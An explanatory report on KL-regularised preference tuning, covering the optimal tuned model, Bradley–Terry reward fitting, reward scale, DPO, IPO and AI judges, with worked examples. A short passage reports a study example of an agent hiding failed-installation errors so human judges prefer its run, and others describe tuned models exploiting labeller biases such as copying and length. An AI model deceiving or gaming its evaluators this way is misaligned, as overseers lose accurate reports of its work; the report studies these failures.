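# What a KL-regularised preference tune can achieve when the reward is unknown

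## What a preference tune does, and why its reward has to be inferred

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model so that people, or an AI judging in their place, prefer its answers. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and instruction tuning, in which it learns from example answers to respond to a request instead of continuing it. Preference tuning teaches what example answers convey badly, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as mostly style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, developers fit a scoring function to the comparisons, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

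Most such tunes also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. If the score were exactly right, a short formula would give the best model obtainable under that penalty. But developers have to infer the score from judgements, and they make errors. The central question about preference tuning is how much of the formula's result still holds despite those errors.

### The objective

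A prompt, x, is the text a user supplies, and a response, y, is the text the model returns. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls a policy. A tune shifts probability from some responses to others. The reference model, π_ref, is the model the tune starts from and stays close to, usually the instruction-tuned one.

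The true reward of a response, r*(x, y), is how good the response is by the judges' standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats it as a latent quantity that every response has but nobody observes. Suppose for now that we can observe it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

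The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the tuned model favours responses that are rare under the reference model. If the tuned model always gave a response with reference probability 0.39, the divergence would be 0.94 nats. If that response had reference probability 0.01, the divergence would be 4.6 nats. The order of the two models matters because the average is taken over the tuned model's responses.

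The tune then tries to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π is the average over the tuned model's responses, and both terms are also averaged over prompts. The KL coefficient β is a price, in units of reward per nat. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this objective to large pretrained language models, following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. In practice they subtracted β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from the score of each sampled response, which comes to the same thing on average. Lambert reports that a KL penalty of this kind is still the most popular way of restraining RLHF in 2026.

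### The best model when the reward is known

Take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

To see that no other model does better, take any candidate q. The definition of π* gives log π_ref = log π* + log Z − r/β. Putting this into the divergence from the reference model yields

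KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖π*) − log Z + E_q[r]/β

and, after multiplying by β and rearranging,

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖π*)

Only the last term depends on q. It is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals π*. So π* is the unique best model, and the objective there equals β · log E_ref[exp(r/β)]. This requires Z to be finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper limit. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the result this way, without calculus. It also notes that physicists know π* as the Boltzmann distribution, that control theorists had the same form by the mid-2000s, and that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

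Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the result, because the constant cancels in Z. Doubling all rewards and β also leaves the result unchanged, so β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their learned reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

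The derivation also shows that maximising J over any restricted set of models means finding the model q in that set with the smallest KL(q‖π*), even when the set does not include π* itself. The tune is in effect an attempt to copy π*, which takes a lot of compute to sample from.

### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, a, b and c. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The true reward is 1 for b and 0 for a and c, so the mean true reward is the probability of b, which starts at 0.39.

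At β = 1 the formula multiplies the weight of b by e, about 2.718, and leaves the others alone. The weights become 0.60, 1.060 and 0.01, which sum to 1.670, and b ends with 1.060/1.670 = 0.635. Other prices work the same way:

| β | probability of a | probability of b (= mean true reward) | probability of c | KL divergence (nats) | value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.390 |
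| 2 | 0.479 | 0.513 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.635 | 0.006 | 0.122 | 0.513 |
| 0.5 | 0.172 | 0.825 | 0.003 | 0.400 | 0.625 |

Responses a and c shrink together, and a stays sixty times as probable as c throughout. As β falls towards zero, b takes everything.

A smaller β always helps here, as it does for any known reward. As 1/β grows, the mean reward under π* rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under π*, which cannot be negative. Lowering β therefore raises the mean reward until the model gives only the best responses available to it.

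If r were the true reward, complete and exact, the penalty would therefore be hard to justify on grounds of reward alone. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for it. It preserves variety in the responses, and it keeps the model in the range where the learned reward is valid. In their experiments on writing style, it was also part of the task, since the labellers judged style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The last two reasons concern a reward that is wrong or incomplete.

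### A price or a cap

A developer can also cap the divergence instead of penalising it, by maximising the mean reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K, where K is the KL budget. The two problems have the same solutions. Suppose π* for some β lies exactly K nats from the reference model. Any other model within K nats has a J no higher than that of π* and a penalty of at most βK, so its mean reward, which is the sum of the two, is no higher than that of π*. In the running example, β = 1 and a budget of 0.122 nats both lead to the model that gives b with probability 0.635.

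The correspondence is one to one up to a ceiling. For rewards of 0 or 1, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that β, the mean reward and the KL divergence each determine the other two, and that the divergence approaches −log A, where A is the reference model's success rate. With A = 0.39 the ceiling is 0.942 nats, and raising the KL budget beyond that has no effect. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which writes β for what is 1/β here, describes the general case, in which varying the coefficient traces out the best available trade-off between reward and divergence. In this report's notation, the slope of that curve is β. In the example, the first 0.031 nats raise the mean reward by 0.123, while going from 0.122 to 0.400 nats raises it by only 0.190.

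With many prompts, a single β corresponds to a cap on the average divergence across prompts, and the divergence varies from prompt to prompt. It is zero for a prompt whose responses are all equally good.

In practice, the two forms are less interchangeable than the mathematics implies. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per step. Their targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing, on continuations of 24 tokens. For summaries they fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03, depending on the dataset.

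A β borrowed from someone else's tune is also a poor guide, because the β needed to reach a given success rate depends on how often the reference model already succeeds. By Dymetman's formula for 0-or-1 rewards, reaching a 90% success rate requires β = 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. The running example would need about 0.38.

### How close training comes to the formula

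The formula gives the optimum over all distributions, but training can reach only those that the neural network can represent and the algorithm can find. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap using a known reward, a classifier they had built to score how positive a text was. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the tuned models fell well short of the optimal reward at a given divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

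Sometimes longer training cannot close the gap between the tuned model and the ideal one. Dymetman constructed a toy case with 27 possible sequences of three tokens, where a sequence earns 1 if its first and last tokens match. The model he tuned could look back only one token, so it could not match the last token to the first in general, but it could repeat the same token three times. At 1/β = 5 it gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences made of a single repeated token, and at 1/β = 10 it gave nearly all of it to one sequence. The ideal model would have kept all nine valid sequences in their original proportions, with about half the probability on the six whose middle token differs from the other two.

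The mean reward in that case still rose to nearly 1, but the tuned model lost variety, which the reward did not measure. So even when the reward is known, the formula gives an upper bound that real tunes only approach, and a low β can reduce qualities that the mean reward does not capture.

### Why nobody can write the reward down

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A simple approximation is easy to propose, but a system that optimises it may do so without doing what anyone wanted. The same difficulty arises with text. Liu and colleagues list safety, politeness, tone and creativity among the properties that are hard to specify through a single correct response, and no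 formula computes an answer's helpfulness from its words.

Ziegler and colleagues tested one plausible stand-in for the reward. They tuned two models to write cheerful continuations, one using the positivity classifier, which they had trained on Amazon reviews, and the other using 5,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred the continuation from the model tuned on comparisons in 77% of cases. The classifier was a reasonable definition of positive sentiment, but it missed much of what the labellers wanted.

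Asking people for the number directly does not work well either. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores, and tests on synthetic tasks indicated that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Christiano and colleagues also found comparisons easier for people in some domains. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which is why comparisons can still be used when people cannot write good enough examples. But a comparison only marks one answer as better than the other, and both may be wrong.

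People also apply different standards. When members of Ziegler's team each picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from options being close in quality, but the team noted that people who understood the task similarly and tried to be consistent still disagreed a good deal.

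Finally, a standard may become apparent only after people have judged. The instructions for the summarisation task told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying, so nobody could have learned from them that labellers would reward it. After 60,000 comparisons, the tuned model was copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its output to summaries written by people in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), acknowledged that the labellers' preferences did not always match the researchers' own. The team suspected that some labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

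### Where a program can do the judging

For some prompts, the reward does not have to be inferred. A program can compare the final line of a mathematics answer with the known solution, or run submitted code against tests. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, such scores are the same every time, cost almost nothing, and are harder for the model to exploit than learned scores. The book recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness is mostly not checkable.

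Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It often uses the same objective, with r equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the running example describes it directly if b is the correct answer. Dymetman notes that some recent work in this area drops the KL penalty as too conservative. This is roughly what one would expect, since there is less for the penalty to protect against when the reward is known.

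Developers in 2025 and 2026 have divided the work along this line. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) calls rule-based and verifier-based rewards the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, and describes learned reward models as the tool for open-ended prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both in sequence to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in 2025. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek began with checkable problems and used example answers and preference-based learning in the final stages to improve the model's language. Even on a checkable task, a developer may want more than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that someone still has to decide whether to reward style, consistency or length, and by how much.

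The same paper describes a third source of reward, the rubric, which has spread to open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses each criterion, and a rule combines the results into one score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the technical report on a later model from the same company. The model's developers kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, they replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number and requires extensive human annotation, with the language model itself, which judged responses with the help of rubrics. They report that a small, diverse set of human annotations was enough.

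Using an AI judge changes how much human labour the judging takes, but it does not make helpfulness something a program can check. The AI judge's score is still an estimate of what people would approve of on reflection, and it can be wrong about a response in the same way as a score fitted to human comparisons. The known-reward formula applies to the estimate, and whether it also holds for the true reward depends on how good the estimate is.

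### The first tests of an inferred reward

Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern form of the method in 2017, on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a neural network reward model to these choices and trained the agent on its reward while collecting more comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no reward function. On some tasks that did have one, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than an agent trained on the real reward, possibly because people's choices gave it more useful guidance along the way.

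Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, and added the KL penalty. Their experiment with the positivity classifier also gave an early measurement of how much is lost by inferring the reward. They hid the classifier's scores from the tune and used the classifier only to answer comparison queries, as a labeller would. Tuning against a reward fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 of these answers raised the classifier's score nearly as much as tuning against the classifier directly.

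On that evidence, almost all of the known-reward result still holds when the reward has to be inferred. But the evidence comes from a single simulated labeller that always picked the continuation with the higher score. Human labellers make mistakes and disagree with one another, so their choices give only noisy evidence of the reward behind them.

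## Turning pairwise judgements into a reward

To infer a reward, developers first collect comparisons. They take a prompt, draw two responses from the reference model and ask a judge which one is better. Repeating this M times gives M prompts, each with a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user chose the second answer. Nobody can tell from that choice alone whether the user liked the name, the caution or the extra detail.

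### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from choices to numbers requires an assumption about how a judge's choice depends on the reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y beats y') = σ(κ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y'))), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The judgement sharpness κ measures how strongly a difference in reward sways the judge. Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. With κ = 1, a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. Lambert describes the same model by giving each response a positive strength, the exponential of its reward, so that the odds of one response beating another are the ratio of their strengths. Economists and psychologists have long used a similar rule to describe choices, but it only approximates how people behave. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in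 *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call the model false in practice but optimistic, because they expect real judges to cause problems at least as bad.

Developers know neither r* nor κ. They set κ to 1 and look for the learned reward r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

L(r̂) = −(1/M) · Σ log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))

In the running example, b has a true reward of 1 and a has a true reward of 0. Suppose a judge with κ = 1 compares them 100 times and b wins 73 times. Both scores start at zero, so the predicted win rate for b is 50%. The slope of the loss with respect to b's score is the predicted win rate minus the observed one, 0.50 − 0.73 = −0.23, and the slope for a's score is +0.23. One gradient step of size 1 therefore moves b to 0.23 and a to −0.23. The gap is now 0.46 and the predicted win rate is 61%. A second step widens the gap to 0.69 and raises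 the prediction to 67%. The steps keep shrinking and the gap settles at log(73/27) = 0.995, close to the true gap of 1.

A real reward model computes scores from features shared across responses, rather than keeping a separate score for each response. Liu and colleagues describe developers building one by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number. If that number is a weighted sum of the features the network computes, fitting the weights is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 features and GPT-3 has 12,288. The shared features let the reward model score responses that nobody has compared, though its scores are less trustworthy for responses unlike those in the data.

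### The constant that comparisons cannot determine

Suppose developers knew κ and had unlimited data, which would give them the exact probability of every choice. Since σ is invertible, each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in reward, and the differences determine every reward up to an added constant. Lang and colleagues restate this result from Skalse and colleagues. Judges only compare responses to the same prompt, so the unknown constant can be different for each prompt.

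This gap in the data does not harm the tune, because the constant also cancels in the formula for π*, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) points out.

The constant does matter when someone uses the scores for another purpose. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another. A score is also not the probability that an answer is correct, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration step before using scores to route requests or block unsafe answers. Developers can also fix the constant by convention. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways: subtracting the average score in the dataset, or scoring every answer relative to "I don't know", which requires a careful choice of penalties.

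In other kinds of reinforcement learning, the constant can change which behaviour earns the most reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes towards a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but the agent now earns 1 point per step and so gains by never reaching the goal. Language-model tunes avoid this because the reward model usually scores the whole response once.

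More comparisons also cannot reveal differences that the judge does not see. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide the error messages from a failed installation. People who see no error may assume the installation succeeded and prefer the run in which the agent hid the error. The fitted reward is then the value people believed they were getting. Lang and colleagues prove that even if developers model those beliefs correctly, quite different rewards would in some cases produce the same choices.

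### Why the scale of the reward matters

Because the fit sets κ to 1, it recovers κ · r* instead of r*. A judge with κ = 2 prefers b to a in 88% of comparisons, so the fitted gap is 2 although the true gap is still 1. Tuning at β = 1 then multiplies the weight of b by e² instead of e, and b ends with probability 0.825 instead of 0.635. The true reward gives the same model at β = 0.5. In general, tuning on the fitted reward at β is equivalent to tuning on the true reward at β/κ.

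| judgement sharpness κ | how often b beats a | fitted gap | effective β when the developer sets β = 1 | mean true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.513 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 1 | 0.635 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.400 |
| no limit | 100% | no limit | 0 | 1.000 | 0.942 |

The mean true reward increases down the table only because the fitted reward ranks the three responses correctly. The developer with the κ = 2 judge has still moved the model more than three times as far as intended, and the tune would also have amplified any errors in the scores.

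A developer can avoid this problem by setting a KL budget K and adjusting β until the measured divergence reaches it, which does not require knowing κ. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which models can be reached by varying β, so the best model within 0.122 nats gives b probability 0.635 for any finite κ. But this works only if κ is the same on all prompts. If judges are sharper on arithmetic than on poetry, the fitted rewards for arithmetic are scaled up, and arithmetic prompts take a larger share of the average divergence.

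Normalising the scores is a weaker remedy. Ziegler and colleagues give the learned reward a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses, which makes β easier to carry from one reward model to another but does not recover the true scale. In the running example, the normalised gap would be 2.05 whatever the judge's sharpness, so β = 1 would always give b a probability of 0.83. Reward models also differ in accuracy, which is another reason to choose β again after changing the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that when β was lowered, overall performance dropped sharply with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but held up much better with a 70-billion-parameter one.

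### Labels without noise

The size of a reward gap affects a judge's choices only through how often the judge picks the worse response. If the judge never does, the better response wins 100 comparisons out of 100, whether its reward is higher by 0.1 or by 10. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat a known choice probability as an equation that the reward must satisfy, and a bare verdict as only an inequality.

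If b always beats a, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, from 0.313 at a gap of 1 to 0.127 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, so no finite gap minimises it. Any scores that put every pair in the right order fit even better when doubled. The final scale depends on when training stops and how strongly the developers penalise large scores, neither of which has anything to do with the responses.

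Noiseless comparisons also don't reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Knox and colleagues prove this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a noiseless judge of outcomes ranks the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so no number of comparisons can show which action is better. The same problem arises in preference tuning on ordinary prompts, because the output is a distribution over responses and the formula uses the sizes of the gaps to set the probabilities.

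*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. Smaller reward models fitted to these labels had the wrong scale. To correct it, the researchers multiplied each learned reward by the number that made its predictions best match soft labels, which record the probability that the gold scores imply for each choice. For example, if one response's learned reward is 5 higher than the other's and its soft label is 0.73, the multiplier is 0.2 and the gap becomes 1.

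Gao and colleagues applied this correction after their experiments. They expected it to make little difference to the tunes themselves, because nearly all of them had no KL penalty. In a tune with a fixed β, the correction has to be made before tuning, because the reward's scale affects the relative strength of the penalty. The correction changes only the overall scale, so it doesn't fix errors in the order of the responses.

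Developers can also fit the reward to soft labels from the start. The loss is then the average of the losses for the two possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), minimising this loss brings the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the labels in KL divergence, just as with ordinary votes. Gao and colleagues had tried drawing each label at random with the gold model's probabilities, which keeps the information about scale, but they found the results noisier. With human judges, soft labels require several people to judge each pair, which multiplies the cost.

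### Tuning without a separate reward model

Fitting a reward model and then tuning against it takes two rounds of training, and in the second the developer has to keep sampling responses from the model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one round without any sampling is enough. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for the best tuned model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

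r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is expensive to compute because it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, and writing π for the model in training, gives

L_DPO(π) = −(1/M) · Σ log σ(β · Δ), where Δ = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

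This is the same loss as before, with β · log(π/π_ref) in place of the learned reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward and prove it can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to the harmless constant. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Without this weighting, the model degenerated in their experiments. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the standard reinforcement-learning pipeline at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue.

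In the running example, 73 wins out of 100 at β = 1 lead to Δ = 0.995. This raises the ratio of b's probability to a's from 0.65 to 1.76, almost exactly the ratio under π*. But c appears in no comparison, so the loss is the same whether its probability is 0.006 or 0.6, as long as b stays 1.76 times as probable as a. In the two-stage method, the explicit KL penalty discourages such a shift towards c. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects in general terms that DPO keeps the ratio between winner and loser near its value in the reference model, but does not keep each probability near its own. In practice, DPO-style training can even make the winners less probable, as long as the losers' probabilities fall further.

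DPO has the same problem with scale as a separate reward model does. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that the coefficient in the DPO loss corresponds to the KL coefficient β multiplied by κ, and that the loss depends on β and κ only through this product. A developer who sets the loss coefficient to 1 when the judge has κ = 2 is therefore training towards the model for β = 0.5.

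The coefficient also affects how fast the model learns, since the gradient is proportional to it. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a fixed learning rate with several coefficients. At 0.0005 the model hardly moved, though the smallest coefficient should have moved it furthest if the coefficient only controlled how heavily divergence was penalised. Divergence peaked at 0.83 per token with a coefficient of 0.002, and was down to 0.54 at 0.01. Optimisers that adapt their step size hide part of this effect, but it returns at very small coefficients. Runs with nearly identical loss curves can differ several-fold in divergence, so the only safe way to learn how far a DPO run has moved the model is to measure the KL divergence directly.

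### When one response always wins

The most serious objection to DPO is that the KL penalty restrains the tune less as the judgements become more certain. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a response that always beats another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between them must be infinite, so the best tuned model gives the loser probability zero. This is true for every β, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite.

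People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of their judgements is often unanimous. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, there is a 52% chance that three judgements will be unanimous. If a dataset holds only one judgement per pair, every pair is unanimous. A DPO run that fully minimised its loss would then give every losing response zero probability, including many that a fifth or half of judges would have chosen.

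Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the two-stage method has the same weakness in principle. The weakness matters less in practice because a separate reward model usually underfits. It has to score many pairs with shared features, and developers often regularise it, so the gaps between its scores stay finite and the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and loses this protection, although stopping training early restores some of it.

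Their remedy begins with a more general objective, which maximises the average of Ψ(p), where p is the probability of beating a comparison response and Ψ is any non-decreasing function, minus the usual KL penalty. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, both DPO and the two-stage method correspond to Ψ(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]. This function has no upper limit, and under it raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p instead. The reward is then the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1. IPO can also train directly on comparisons, with the loss

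(Δ − 1/(2β))²

averaged over the pairs. Once Δ reaches 1/(2β), widening it further makes the loss worse, so even a unanimous pair has a finite target.

Suppose a noiseless judge in the running example always prefers b and is indifferent between a and c. Against responses drawn from the reference model, b wins 80.5% of the time and a wins 30.5%, a gap of 0.5. The known-reward formula still applies under IPO, with the win rate in place of r*, so at β = 1 the probability of b ends at 0.513. DPO trained to completion on all the pairs would raise it to 1. With a κ = 1 judge, the gap in win rates is only 0.23 and IPO gives b a probability of 0.446, well below the 0.635 that the known reward gives. A smaller β would make up the difference in this example, but not in general, because win rates compress the gaps between the best responses.

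The evidence that IPO is better in practice is thin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested it on small illustrative problems. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on fresh comparisons from an AI judge. IPO beat the reference responses less often than DPO on helpfulness (80% against 90%) and slightly more often on harmlessness (85% against 84%).

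A simpler fix keeps DPO but treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε. The loss is then lowest at a finite implicit reward gap, where the predicted win rate is 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, that gap is 2.2. This works like a soft label, except that the developer chooses one value for all pairs.

### Human and AI judges

Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do, mainly because they are cheaper. A 2024 comparison by Lee and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, put the cost of AI feedback at a tenth of that of human feedback. It is harder to establish whether an AI judge measures the same reward as a human judge.

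He and colleagues measured how often ten language models agreed with human labels on 1,000 comparisons each for summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model judged the pairs in two ways, by scoring each response on its own and by choosing between the two. Scoring gave higher agreement for every model on every task with usable results.

| AI judge and method | summaries | helpfulness | harmlessness |
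|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, separate scores | 79% | 74% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, pairwise choice | 73% | 68% | 60% |
| GPT-4, separate scores | 76% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-4, pairwise choice | 73% | 74% | 56% |
| Qwen2 7B, separate scores | 67% | 72% | 62% |
| Qwen2 7B, pairwise choice | 66% | 66% | 61% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably agree with people more often. But 100% agreement is the wrong standard, because human labels are noisy. If the judge in the running example has κ = 1, someone who knew the true reward would agree with only 73% of the labels on b against a. An AI judge that agrees with people 75% of the time might be close to the highest possible agreement or far below it, depending on how often people agree with one another on the same pairs.

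Position bias, a tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second, may account for some of the low pairwise figures. He and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always chose the first response would score 50%.

If the judge gives probabilities, averaging them over both orders removes the bias towards one side but can distort the size of the gap. Suppose the true gap is 1, κ is 1 and coming first adds 1 to a response's score. The judge prefers the better response with probability 0.88 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. The average is 0.69, which corresponds to a gap of 0.80. Averaging the log-odds, 2 and 0, gives the correct gap of 1.

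Bias towards length is harder to remove because swapping the order of the answers does not reveal it. If judges favour longer answers, the Bradley–Terry fit counts length as part of the reward, and the tune produces longer answers. In He and colleagues' helpfulness experiments, responses averaged 275 characters after DPO on a fixed dataset and 654 after DPO on fresh comparisons from an AI judge. The win rate rose from 81% to 90%, but GPT-4-Turbo decided the wins and may also favour length. The second run also used fresh responses, which may account for some of the growth. In the harmlessness experiments, responses shrank from 115 characters to 45. He and colleagues' own method, which trains on AI scores, reached a 93% win rate on helpfulness with only 362 characters.

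An evaluation can miss such biases if its judge is an AI similar to the one that supplied the labels. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that scores on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 judges, were highest at the lowest β tested, even as other abilities declined. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so fitting those preferences more closely raised the AlpacaEval score.

People have biases too. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers, for example, rewarded copying. But the random part of human error averages out over many people, while an AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so asking the same model ten times does not provide ten independent judgements. If the model gives the same verdict each time, the labels are also noiseless, which leaves the reward's scale undetermined. The developer can avoid this by recording the probability that the model assigns to each verdict, not only the verdict.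 That probability is the model's confidence and may not match the share of people who would agree, so it needs recalibration on at least some pairs that several people have judged.

### Recovering the strength of a preference

Asking for ratings is the most direct way to learn how much better one response is. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the difference between two ratings to the usual comparison. One of their losses is the DPO loss plus a penalty for departing from the rating gap:

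(rating gap − β · Δ)² / (2V)

where V is the variance of the error in the rating gap. If b beats a once, DPO alone would widen their gap without limit. If the judge also rates b higher by 1, and V = 1, the implicit reward gap stops at 1.23. A smaller V, for more reliable ratings, brings it closer to 1.

Ratings help most when the gaps in reward are large. With κ = 1, a response that is better by 5 loses about 7 comparisons in 1,000, and one that is better by 6 loses between 2 and 3. Telling the two apart from votes alone takes a great many comparisons, which is why the known error bounds for comparison-only methods grow exponentially with the range of the reward. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove this exponential growth, and that the benefit persists under a certain amount of noise. In tests starting from three language models, two of their methods had higher average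 win rates than DPO and IPO. Both benchmarks rely on AI judges, which may share biases with the AI systems that commonly supply ratings.

The reliability of scores depends on who gives them. Ziegler and colleagues' human labellers struggled to score consistently, while He and colleagues' AI judges did better when they scored responses than when they chose between them. But He and colleagues checked only whether the better response got the higher score. An AI judge could pass that test even if the gaps between its scores were the wrong size.

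A developer who has a measure of preference strength can also add it to DPO as a margin, so that the loss requires a larger gap where the preference is stronger. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this margin its own coefficient, separate from β, so that the weight on strength can be changed without changing the penalty on divergence.

Response times, which can be recorded during labelling, can also indicate the strength of a preference. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are faster than others and some texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one person. It ranks the judgements in each group from fastest to slowest and fits a reward that gives faster choices larger gaps.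 When each group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. In tests with simulated choices and response times, it needed 61% to 83% of the data to match the ordinary fit's accuracy. The ranking provides information about the relative sizes of gaps but not their overall scale, so the developer still has to choose β by measuring the divergence.

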